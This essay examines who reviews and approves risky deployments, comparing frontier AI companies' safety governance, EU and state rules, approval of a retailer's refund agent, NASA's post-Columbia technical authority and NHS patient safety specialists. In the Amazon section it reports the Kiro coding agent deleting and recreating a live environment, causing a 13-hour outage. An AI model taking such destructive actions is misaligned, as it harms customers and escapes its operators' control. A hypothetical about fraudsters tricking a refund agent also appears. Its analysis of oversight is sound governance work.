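Anthropic has since changed the policy several times. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, effective July 8, as current. It was the third version to take effect in ten weeks. The recent changes give the board and the Trust a larger role.

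According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must now approve if Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its model's marginal risk is small. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Extra approval makes sense here because a company that is behind its competitors will find it very easy to believe that its own model makes little difference.

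OpenAI has a similar exception but doesn't require the signatures. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm what the rival did and conclude that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It also has to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's framework doesn't require the board's approval.

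Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April, lets the Trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers (Signal and Syntax, *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review*, 2026). This partly settles who appoints the reviewer, because attentive trustees can stop management from hiring a friendly firm.

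Anthropic also reviews models before its own staff use them, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on this process. In another section, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Claude knows more about some of this than most outside reviewers, but it is far less independent.

If the scaling officer and the chief executive both have to agree, a disagreement should mean that the model waits, but this depends largely on who can replace the officer and how quickly. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. An outsider can't tell from this whether the officer, the board or the Trust could have imposed the same pause on an unwilling chief executive.

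### Google DeepMind's councils

When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan and submits it to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" for approval. In a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, the company gives three examples of these bodies: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

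On paper, these councils have more power than OpenAI's advisory group because they approve plans rather than advise on them. But the company introduces them with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which council has to approve a given plan, or whether a refusal by one of them would be enough to stop it. That could matter a good deal, because two of the councils belong to the laboratory and the third to its parent company.

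Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, has led its own council on AGI safety, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, has co-chaired its other council. Both have the standing to stop a plan, but they also work every day with the people whose plans they would be stopping.

### Meta automates the first answer

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 gave decisions about its most dangerous models to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta made a bigger change that year to the ordinary reviews that most new features go through.

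For years, human reviewers at Meta had to approve changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp before users got them. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill out a questionnaire about its project, and an AI system would immediately return a list of risks and requirements. The team would confirm that it had met the requirements before launch.

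In practice, this automated review is closer to the embedded model than to independent review, because the team supplies the information and then checks its own compliance. A team that doesn't realize its feature could expose teenagers to strangers is unlikely to report that risk in the questionnaire.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated ones. The argument for this is good, because a person who has to approve a hundred harmless changes a week will probably start skimming, and may skim a harmful one too. But the documents NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in its risk organization and cited the shift to automation. Those cuts will make it harder to return a category of decisions to human review.

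| Company | Who examines the risk | Who decides | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse the decision | Who conducts the reviews between stages |
| Anthropic | Responsible scaling officer, using staff reports | Officer and chief executive under the 2025 rules; the board and Trust must also approve some decisions | What happens if the officer and chief executive disagree |
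| Google DeepMind | Safety and compliance councils | The councils approve response plans | Which council must approve, and who can overrule it |
| Meta | For most product changes, an AI system working from the team's answers | The product team; a leadership team for the most dangerous models | Who decides that a change needs a human expert |

None of the four has publicly answered all five questions about independence. They disclose the most about who decides and the least about pay and appraisal, which is unfortunate because Boeing's review panel found that the pressure persisted in salaries and layoff rankings.

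### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to telling developers where to put their reviewers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security has signatories divide responsibility for the most serious risks among four roles:

- The board, or a committee of it, oversees how the company manages the risks.
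- Executives such as the head of research or product own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that it is all working.

This is the three lines model with a board above it. The rule about the monitoring executive is the most specific, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision in July to put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to somebody else, such as its chief compliance officer. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names the Irish board as overseer but does not name an executive as monitor.

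OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the AI Act still applies to it. The code doesn't require the monitoring executive to have a veto, so a company could comply with a chief risk officer who has no power to stop anything.

The AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A bank can't satisfy this rule by assigning a junior analyst who isn't allowed to overrule the system. But the rule doesn't cover whom the overseer reports to, and an ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which had been due to start in August 2026.

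American states have mostly let companies decide where safety review sits. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their internal governance practices and how they review safety evidence when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it doesn't prescribe who should do the reviewing. Illinois's law of July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such an audit could reveal, for example, that a company had overruled all six of its safety group's objections to launches.

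### Who approves a bought agent?

A company that buys an agent gets little help from any of this. Singapore's IMDA framework is voluntary and doesn't specify which department should approve an agent. IMDA asks buyers to allocate responsibilities clearly and to decide in advance which of the agent's actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, need a person's approval. It also recommends checking whether the people giving approval still pay attention, since those who approve many requests may stop reading them.

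This advice is useful for individual actions, but somebody also has to approve the agent as a whole, including the list of actions it can take without approval. If the product manager writes that list alone, human approval covers only the actions the product manager was already worried about.

Survey evidence on who does this job is limited. In a July 2024 McKinsey survey of about 1,500 people, 28 percent of respondents at organizations using AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17 percent said the board was. Respondents' companies often centralized AI risk and compliance but were more likely to spread technical staff across the business. This suggests that many buyers were closer to the independent model than to the embedded one.

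The survey is old, though, and few of those companies were using agents yet. The answers are also hard to interpret. At a company with 20,000 employees, the chief executive may be "responsible for AI governance", but someone further down approves the permissions of a new invoice agent, and the survey had no question about who that is.

### Amazon adds a second pair of eyes

Amazon is a rare public example of a company that changed its approval rules after an incident with an agent. It builds the coding agent, Kiro, so it isn't an ordinary buyer, but the people in this case were using Kiro to do their jobs.

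In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a live system in December. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. A service customers use to track their cloud spending went down for 13 hours in part of China.

Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. It attributed the outage to user error, saying that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. It also called the interruption small. But it confirmed that it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

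Amazon's explanation is probably right, though incomplete, and it makes the case more useful because nobody had to discover anything strange about the AI model. One person had been able to give an agent enough access to delete something important, and now a second person has to agree. Because that person is a colleague, this is a required signature within the embedded model of review. A colleague can easily spot that an agent has too much access, but may be less good at refusing it when they share the same deadline.

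In March the Financial Times reported a further change, in Amazon's retail business. After several outages, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve changes they had made with AI. Amazon disputed how much AI had to do with the outages, so this is weaker evidence that an agent's failure changed the rules.

### How an approval goes out of date

Amazon's agent caused trouble because of a permission. A new model, instruction or tool can also cause trouble, and any of these can be introduced long after the review.

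Sometimes two changes that are harmless separately are unsafe together. Suppose the marketing team instructs the refund agent to pay gold-level customers without the usual checks. A month later, another team lets the agent update customer records to correct addresses. A customer may now be able to persuade the agent to make them a gold member and then ask for a refund. A reviewer who looked at each change separately could reasonably have approved both.

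Repeating the full review after every change isn't practical either. A team that edits an agent's instructions weekly, adds a tool or permission monthly and changes the model three times a year makes 67 changes a year. At two days per review, reviewing that one agent would take 134 working days, more than half of a reviewer's year, and the company would soon look for ways to avoid review.

OpenAI requires a new assessment when a significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers train it further or download it, means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Small updates need one only if they make the model unexpectedly more capable. This saves a great deal of work, but someone has to notice when a small update has that effect.

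For its reports under European law, OpenAI lists further triggers, including new training that changes what a model can do, new connections to the company's own systems that increase risk, and serious incidents. It also checks every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Skipping the update is less sensible if someone is relying on the report during that month than if the report is only a formality.

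The same document contains a better idea for buyers. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. A retailer could do this in two lines, so the next product manager would know what the reviewer had assumed. For example, its approval of a refund agent might lapse if the vendor replaced the model or if the agent gained the ability to change a customer's record.

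Even a careful list of changes can miss a use that nobody thought about. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in August and revised its earlier risk assessment to be less favorable. An approval that depends on the filters is valid only where they are on, so a reviewer needs a list of everywhere the model is running as well as a list of what has changed.

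Buyers also have to deal with changes made by the vendor. Many vendors let customers stay on a specific version of a model for a while but eventually retire it. The buyer's reviewer should know the retirement date and have time to rerun the tests on the new model before then. Otherwise, the company will end up approving the new model because the old one is about to stop working.

### Raising a refund limit from $50 to $5,000

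Suppose a retailer's AI customer-service agent can refund up to $50 without approval, and employees handle larger claims. The product manager wants to raise the limit to $5,000. An engineer could do this in about a minute by changing one number in a settings file.

The product manager has a good case. Say the agent pays 1,960 small refunds a day, averaging $25, and half a percent of them are mistakes. Those mistakes cost about $245 a day. Employees handle another 40 claims a day, averaging $1,000. If the agent took these over and made mistakes at the same rate, it would get one wrong every five days, at an average cost of $200 a day. The retailer might happily pay that to settle large claims in seconds and free several people for other work.

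But the agent would probably make mistakes more often under the new limit, because many more criminals would spend an evening trying to trick it out of $5,000 than out of $50. If somebody finds a story that works and uses it from 100 accounts overnight, the retailer loses $5,000 under the old limit and $500,000 under the new one. Months of good results at $50 are poor evidence of how the agent would do at $5,000, because hardly anyone was trying to trick it.

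Someone outside the product team should therefore make the decision. The team knows the agent best, but it gets the credit for faster refunds, while the company would bear most of the loss. A product manager who wants the higher limit is also unlikely to question the assumption behind their own estimate.

The outside reviewer could approve the change with conditions. They could have people try to trick the agent before the change, and allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order. They could raise the limit to $500 first and watch for a month. They could also cap total refunds above $50 at $60,000 a day. These normally come to about $40,000 a day, so the cap would rarely affect honest customers, and it would reduce the most the retailer could lose in a night from $500,000 to $60,000. A finance executive could then decide whether the retailer is willing to risk that much. If the product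 manager still thinks the conditions are too strict, one named person, perhaps the chief operating officer, should be able to overrule the reviewer in writing.

Most changes to an approved agent don't need another review. The team can approve a change itself if the change keeps the agent within limits the reviewer has already accepted and the agent still passes the agreed tests.

| Change | Who approves it | Why |
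|---|---|---|
| Rewording a greeting | The team | It gives the agent no new power |
| Lowering the limit or removing a tool | The team, at once | It reduces the possible damage |
| Raising the limit from $50 to $60 | The team, if the reviewer has accepted a range up to $100 | The reviewer has already considered losses of this size |
| Rewriting the instructions on who qualifies for a refund | The team, if the agent passes tests that the reviewer chose | The change could alter many payments, but tests can catch most errors |
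| Letting the agent read delivery dates | The team | It can't change anything, and the data isn't very sensitive |
| Letting the agent edit customer records | The outside reviewer | It could make other approved rules unsafe |
| Switching to a new model | The outside reviewer | The old test results may no longer apply |
| Raising the limit to $5,000 | The outside reviewer, with a finance executive accepting the risk | It attracts fraud and greatly increases the possible loss |
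| Launching despite a failed test | The outside reviewer | The team shouldn't excuse itself from its own test |

A team in a hurry could get around this table by raising the limit in small steps. Each $50 increase looks minor, but 99 of them take the limit from $50 to $5,000. The retailer should compare each new version with the last one the reviewer approved, rather than with last week's.

The team could also describe a big change as a small one, perhaps sincerely. For example, it might write "address correction" in the plan when the change lets the agent edit customer records. So the reviewer, not the team, should decide which row of the table a doubtful change belongs in, as OpenAI's advisory group does for doubtful models. The reviewer should also check a few of the team's own approvals each month to see whether the team has started treating bigger changes as small.

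A small retailer may not have a safety reviewer, but someone from its fraud department could do this particular job quite well. They wouldn't need to know how the model works to ask what happens when a hundred people tell it the same lie, and they don't report to the person who wants the higher limit.

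## What NASA set up after the Columbia accident, and how it was revised

When NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven on February 1, 2003, it already had a safety office at headquarters, safety staff at its centers, and a rule that the safety office had to sign off before every launch. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken the front edge of the left wing. Sixteen days later, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure.

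According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA's organizational culture was as much to blame as the foam. NASA has since tried two versions of an independent technical authority. It gave up the first within about two years and still uses the second.

### A program that controlled its own checks

The shuttle program bought safety services from NASA's centers, so the people checking the program depended on it for their pay. NASA (2007) later estimated that program and project managers had controlled about 99 percent of the money for shuttle safety work. The other 1 percent paid for some supervisors' time and about $2 million a year of independent assessment. Congress's auditors had recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA never introduced it.

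At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the center, the shuttle program and the headquarters safety office at the same time. Before each launch, this person ran a safety review for headquarters that was meant to be independent but covered their own work. NASA's inspector general had criticized the overlapping jobs in March 2001.

NASA required the headquarters safety office, which was outside the program, to sign the certificate of flight readiness. But the safety staff couldn't do detailed analyses of their own. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the staff could either rubber-stamp the program's decisions or argue against them in a meeting where the other side nearly always knew more.

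The program also granted waivers from its own technical requirements. NASA kept a list of 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

Foam wasn't supposed to come off the tank at all, but it came off so often that managers treated it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece damaged part of a booster. Managers recorded this as an "action" item instead of the more serious "in-flight anomaly", and cleared the next shuttle to fly even though they had no convincing explanation of why the foam had come off. During Columbia's flight, the head of the mission management team looked up the reasoning behind that decision and called it "lousy" in an email.

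### Requests for pictures of the wing

Engineers noticed the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. The strike was bigger than any they had seen, and the film didn't show whether it had damaged the wing. Over the next few days, people at NASA made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which would have come from government spy satellites or telescopes.

The team analyzing the damage sent its request for pictures through engineering management at Johnson, where its members felt more comfortable, instead of through the people running the mission. Managers took the pictures for something the engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. They tried to find out who had a "mandatory requirement" for them, paid less attention to why anyone wanted them, and then turned the request down. The engineers never realized that the managers hadn't meant the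 refusal to be final.

The program expected the engineers to prove that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe, but they needed the pictures to prove it. Without them, the engineers used a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. The board thought managers should have asked for proof that Columbia was unharmed. A product manager makes the same mistake by refusing to let a tester see an agent's logs until the tester proves that the agent is dangerous.

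Safety representatives attended meetings of the damage team, the mission support engineers, and the mission managers, but they hardly spoke. One safety contractor asked about the damage analysis, was told it was adequate, and did not pursue it. The most senior safety representative at headquarters deferred to the program's managers on whether to get pictures. Engineers on the damage team told investigators that they had feared ridicule if they pressed their concerns.

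It is hard to say whether pictures would have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA worked out that it could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by February 10 if it had recognized the damage early enough. Columbia's crew could have lasted until February 15. NASA judged a rescue challenging but feasible, though it would have needed a flawless countdown and exposed a second crew to the same danger from falling foam.

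### What the board recommended

The board considered asking NASA only to improve its procedures, but decided that this wouldn't be enough. It made three recommendations about structure instead. The first, numbered R7.5-1, was for an independent Technical Engineering Authority. As listed in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations*, the authority would at a minimum:

- develop and maintain technical standards for every shuttle project and element
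- be the "sole waiver-granting authority for all technical standards"
- analyze trends and risks at every level, from subsystems to the whole enterprise
- own the systems for analyzing possible failures and reporting hazards
- analyze hazards across the shuttle as a whole
- decide what is and isn't an anomalous event
- independently verify that the shuttle is ready to launch
- approve the terms of the program for recertifying the shuttle.

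NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost."

Recommendation R7.5-2 was to give the headquarters safety office "direct line authority" over the shuttle program's entire safety organization, along with its own resources. Recommendation R7.5-3 was to strengthen the integration office so that it could deal with every part of the shuttle. That office had handled everything except the orbiter, even though the danger came from one part of the shuttle hitting another.

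R7.5-1 answers most of the five questions about independence, but it doesn't name anyone who could overrule the authority. People with sole power to grant waivers and no responsibility for the schedule might refuse too often, and the program would have had no one to appeal to except, presumably, the head of the agency.

The board drew on the Navy's submarine program and on the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the Air Force before launch. Launches it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The two groups may have used different rockets and spent different amounts on preparation, so the independent check probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

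Before flying again, NASA only had to produce a detailed plan for these changes. The board didn't require it to have finished making them.

### The first design: warrants from the chief engineer

In July 2003, before the board reported, NASA announced a reform of its own, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, based at its Langley center in Virginia. The center brings in specialists from across NASA, industry and universities to test or analyze a problem independently of the program that has it. An engineer who thinks a program has misjudged a risk can ask the center for a second opinion, but the center can't grant waivers or stop a launch.

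At a September 2003 hearing, published as the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), committee chairman Sherwood Boehlert worried that NASA was promoting changes to its safety organization that didn't address the problems the board had found, though he didn't say which changes he meant. The new center gave engineers somewhere to take their concerns, but it left the shuttle program in charge of its own waivers. A NASA team led by Al Diaz accepted the board's diagnosis, writing in *Organizational Structure* that the agency's safety and engineering organizations "lack authority and independence."

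The larger reform came in November 2004, when NASA issued its policy for an Independent Technical Authority. The agency's chief engineer held the authority and delegated it by issuing warrants to proven experts. Each warrant gave one person authority over a particular system or engineering discipline. The chief engineer soon issued warrants in 26 areas, including every major shuttle system. NASA wanted the authority to rest with individuals rather than organizations, so it would always be clear who had made a decision. Warrant holders had a budget separate from the programs'.

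The bolt catchers on the shuttle's boosters show how a waiver would have worked under the new system. These parts catch heavy bolts when the boosters separate from the fuel tank. NASA required them to be 1.4 times as strong as the expected load, but tests after the accident found they were only 0.956 times as strong, so NASA redesigned them. To keep flying the old ones, the program would have had to ask the warrant holder who owned the requirement for a waiver. Engineers known as trusted agents would have helped check the program's analysis, and the warrant holder, who had no launch date to meet, would have approved or refused the request.

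For safety staff, NASA set up something close to the split model rather than following R7.5-2 exactly. The shuttle program's safety manager still reported to the program manager, but the head of safety at headquarters could now choose, remove and appraise the safety manager. The centers, rather than the programs, decided how much safety work to do and pay for. Center directors and their safety directors could also suspend an operation.

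### How an authority loses its influence

NASA asked Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues to assess the new authority's risks. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes their approach, which treated safety as a problem of control, like keeping a room at the right temperature. A safety organization can fail if it lacks either accurate information or the power to correct what is wrong.

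They first wrote down that the authority was supposed to prevent bad engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. Next they mapped everyone's responsibilities and looked for gaps and overlaps. Then they asked how each responsibility could go wrong. The authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long to decide, or decide well without affecting what people built. This produced a list of 250 risks, most of which they found hard to dismiss.

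*Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) uses the chief engineer's duty to maintain technical standards as an example. The chief engineer might never write the standards, write poor ones, let outside pressure weaken them, or fail to update them as conditions changed.

The researchers also built a computer simulation of the shuttle program, with nine connected parts covering areas including staffing, launch rates and what people learn from incidents. They ran it 200 times, varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction.

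In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority soon became highly credible, and risk stayed low for a long time. Its influence then slowly declined because people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work.

In the other runs, the authority started with too few resources or too little power over operations. Its credibility rose briefly and then collapsed, and accidents became frequent. The simulated NASA responded by spending more on safety, but the authority had lost too much credibility to use the money. The authority's overworked staff granted many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

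Waivers were a poor early warning because they piled up only after risk had begun to rise. The number of problems under investigation was more useful because it rose along with the risk. Dulac and colleagues thought the best sign of the authority's health might be whether it could keep recruiting the most respected engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. An AI company could watch for the same sign. If its best engineers stop applying to the safety office, it may be because they have noticed that the office's advice is ignored.

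The researchers also found a weakness in the design. The warrant holders were independent of the program, but they got much of their information from trusted agents, who also worked on the projects under review. These agents had no protection from project deadlines and might start to cut corners if too many problems arrived at once. The researchers suggested that spreading technical decisions among more people could relieve the bottleneck.

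The researchers chose the equations and the range of assumptions themselves, drawing on accident reports, books, interviews and Leveson's long experience with NASA, so the results don't mean that NASA had a three-in-four chance of success. Part of their funding came from the office that ran the authority, although their findings weren't especially flattering to it. The simulation is most useful for explaining how a safety office could decline without anyone deciding to weaken it.

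### Two verdicts from one task group

NASA's administrator had appointed an outside task group to judge whether the agency had met the 15 recommendations required before it could fly again. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) concluded in June 2005 that NASA had fully met 12, including those on management. The new authority took technical requirements out of the shuttle program's direct control, and the people ruling on waivers no longer had a budget or schedule to protect.

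In observations added to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, seven members of the group (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) wrote that judging the recommendations one at a time gave too favorable an impression. They had repeatedly seen managers make mandatory goals optional when the work became difficult. They also described teams building or modifying hardware before anyone had written its requirements, and people skipping useful technical work because it wouldn't fit a launch date that then slipped anyway.

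At a design review in February 2005, a senior program manager remarked that parts didn't have to be certified to fly and that the program could get waivers if necessary. Nobody objected, including the more senior people at the table. The warrant system was already in place, so the manager either expected warrant holders to be generous with waivers or didn't take them very seriously.

The team responsible for the fuel tank planned a subtler way to avoid the waiver process. People had often criticized the shuttle program for having too many waivers. Instead of asking for more, the team would list the gaps in the tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", which it argued would make waivers unnecessary. Crippen and colleagues gave the team credit for writing the gaps down, but objected that the document obscured how many requirements the tank didn't meet. Sole power over waivers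 constrains a program much less if the program can decide that it doesn't need one.

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center also had trouble being heard. Its head, Ralph Roe, formally asked NASA to pause work on new computer models of debris so his experts could evaluate them. NASA ignored the request, though the center and others later did limited reviews.

The seven members offered observations rather than formal conclusions, and they also praised much of NASA's workforce. They wrote before the shuttle flew again in July 2005, so their criticism applies to the period of the first design, not the later revision.

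### The revision under Michael Griffin

Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005 and began to revise the authority late that year. NASA described the warrant system as still in place in October 2006, and issued new rules for managing its space projects in March 2007.

The revision moved technical authority into the ordinary management of NASA's centers, where most of the agency's engineers work. This authority runs from the administrator through the chief engineer and the center directors to the engineers assigned to each program or project. The safety and medical staffs have similar lines of authority. A project doesn't appoint, pay or appraise the engineer who holds authority over it, although some of these engineers do a second job for the project.

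NASA made the change for practical reasons. The engineers who knew the most about a system usually worked at a center, and the warrant holders already depended on them for information. Giving the decision to someone else could also make those engineers feel less responsible for the result. And a few warrant holders had to rule on many questions, which created the bottleneck Leveson's team had warned about.

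| | Before the accident | First design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants a waiver | The shuttle program | A warrant holder | The technical authority responsible for the requirement |
| Who pays that person | The program | A separate technical authority budget | A budget outside the project |
| Whom that person answers to | Program managers | The chief engineer | The center's engineering management, and above it the chief engineer |
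| Main source of information | The program and its contractors | Trusted agents, who also worked on projects | A seat on the project's boards and colleagues at the center |

The new rules also set out a formal path for dissent. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it anyway, or file a dissenting opinion. If they file one, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and jointly present them to the next level of management. Under this process, managers would have had to address the reasons of the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, and the engineers would have known whether the answer they received was final.

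However, the dissent path works only if someone is willing to file a dissent. It does little to help an engineer who is afraid of ridicule, and people can easily avoid a fight by choosing to disagree but support the decision. In 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching shuttle flight STS-121, but chose not to appeal when Griffin decided to go ahead.

The revision arguably weakened the independence the board had asked for. The board wanted an authority with no connection to schedule or cost. A center's engineering managers don't run the projects, but their center competes for project work, and they may worry that repeatedly delaying projects will hurt its chances of getting the next one. The engineers also meet with project staff every week, so they are more likely to adopt the project's priorities than a warrant holder who answered to headquarters would be.

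I think NASA's argument about expertise is still the stronger one for most decisions, because the first design was less independent than it looked.

Warrant holders had their own budget, but much of what they knew came from engineers with project deadlines. The revision openly accepted this closeness to the projects and tried instead to protect the engineers' pay and appraisals. The revised arrangement is weakest at the top, where the associate administrator, who is responsible for NASA's programs, is now also chief engineer. The engineering and program reporting lines therefore meet one step below the administrator.

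### Starliner

The revised system had a hard test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it could not fully control its movement. It docked safely, but NASA and Boeing spent the summer debating whether the astronauts should return in it.

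Boeing argued that its Starliner capsule was safe. NASA badly wanted Starliner to succeed, but it decided in August that it couldn't be sure enough and brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March. Doubt about the spacecraft had counted against using it, which was the reverse of what had happened with Columbia.

The investigation NASA published in February 2026 was much less reassuring about how the agency had reached that point. Starliner had also had thruster trouble on earlier uncrewed flights, and investigators found that NASA and Boeing had often applied a fix or accepted the problem as unexplained without finding the underlying cause. NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced its technical decisions. Arguments over how to bring the crew home had turned unprofessional, and some people said managers dismissed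 views that didn't fit the result they wanted. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the failures of leadership and decision-making troubled him more than the faulty hardware.

NASA's technical authorities took part in the reviews that cleared Starliner to carry people, so their independence from the program's budget wasn't enough to stop the flight. One reason is that NASA had bought a service from Boeing under a contract that limited its involvement in the design. The investigation found that this left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule confidently. A hospital that buys an AI agent is in a similar position.

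NASA was also slow to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and did so only when it published the investigation. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had already criticized the delay for leaving people unsure who was responsible for the risk. The Columbia board had wanted an independent authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, partly to prevent this sort of confusion.

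Contracting causes trouble elsewhere at NASA. In August 2024 the agency's inspector general reported that Boeing didn't have enough trained and experienced workers at the New Orleans factory where it builds parts of NASA's moon rocket. Government inspectors had issued 71 requests for corrective action there in two years. The inspectors couldn't impose financial penalties themselves, and NASA declined to do so when the inspector general recommended it.

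### Twenty-two flights without a loss

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weaker evidence for the reforms than it seems. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and at that rate NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely. The shuttle had also flown 87 times between the Challenger and Columbia accidents without losing a crew, under the safety organization that the board later condemned.

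Besides changing its organization, NASA removed the piece of foam that had destroyed Columbia, installed better cameras, and had astronauts inspect the wings in orbit. Any of these changes might have prevented an accident, regardless of who controlled the waivers.

The record is too thin to show which version of the authority was better, because the shuttle flew only four times between the first warrants and the new rules of March 2007, and NASA never ran the two versions side by side.

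NASA's history shows how people can get around a safety authority without overruling it. Before Columbia's last flight, managers filed a foam strike as an action item instead of an anomaly. The fuel tank team recorded missing certifications in a document that wasn't a waiver. NASA didn't classify Starliner's flight as a mishap for more than a year. In each case, the problem never reached the reviewer under a classification that required a decision, so the refund agent's reviewer, rather than its team, should classify doubtful changes.

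## What studies of hospital safety officers show

Hospitals have several kinds of safety staff, and researchers have measured the effects of some. Patient safety specialists advise the whole organization, pharmacists join doctors on their rounds, and infection control staff track infections that patients catch in the hospital. Radiation safety officers can stop a treatment, and clinical safety officers sign off on software. The roles with the most power don't have the best evidence that they work, though this is partly because nobody has tested the effect of power separately.

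### Patient safety specialists

In 2019 the National Health Service (NHS) in England announced a new role, the patient safety specialist, and asked each of its organizations to name at least one by late 2020. NHS England's *Identifying patient safety specialists* (2020) describes them as full-time senior experts and "captains of the team". They lead, train and advise, but cannot veto what a ward does.

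Martin, Pralat and colleagues (2024), in *Professionalising patient safety*, interviewed 15 people, most of them national officials who had designed or overseen the safety specialist role. One recalled that safety alerts used to reach someone junior, who would replace the faulty chemical in a test and consider the job done. A senior specialist was supposed to see what else the fault might affect and have the standing to act on it.

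The researchers also sent a survey to all 800 or so specialists in England, and 184 answered it between December 2022 and March 2023. Many had little time set aside for the role. Of those who reported their hours, 38 percent had no protected time and only 16 percent had at least four days a week. About one in ten respondents was their organization's only specialist and had a day a week or less. One respondent complained of being "constantly pulled to plug gaps in other areas".

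The original plan partly explains this. According to Q Community's *A new national patient safety strategy for the NHS*, the aim was to develop people who already worked on safety rather than create new posts. Many organizations seem to have given the title to someone who already had a full-time job, without changing that job.

In the survey, 72 percent of respondents said they could reach their organization's board when they needed to, but only 24 percent thought the organization gave specialists enough time. Specialists who never have time to visit a ward won't have much to tell the board, even if they can reach it.

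A limited budget can also force a choice between a more senior safety officer and one with more time for the role. THIS Institute, a Cambridge research center, ran the evaluation until March 2024. Its publication *The patient safety specialist role* covers the later stages, which included six focus groups with 32 specialists and interviews with 26 specialists and colleagues. Some organizations could afford a full-time specialist only at a lower grade. On balance, participants thought having enough time mattered more than a higher grade, although higher grades usually brought more direct access to the board. Participants also said they needed a clear link to a board member who cared about patient safety.

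Urgent work tended to take time away from the work safety specialists thought mattered most. More than half of the survey's respondents ranked moving toward a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without fear of unfair blame, among their top three priorities. Only 26 percent said it was among the three things that took most of their time. But some of the urgent work was useful because it took specialists onto the wards and showed them how people really worked. THIS Institute's *New forms of expertise and what they mean for healthcare professions* reports that specialists often ended up checking whether staff had followed procedures, but made more progress when they worked with clinicians to improve a service.

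These findings come from people describing their own jobs. Fewer than a quarter of specialists answered the survey, and NHS England helped choose the first people to be interviewed. Most respondents (58 percent) felt they could make a positive difference to safety, but the researchers didn't measure whether patients were harmed less.

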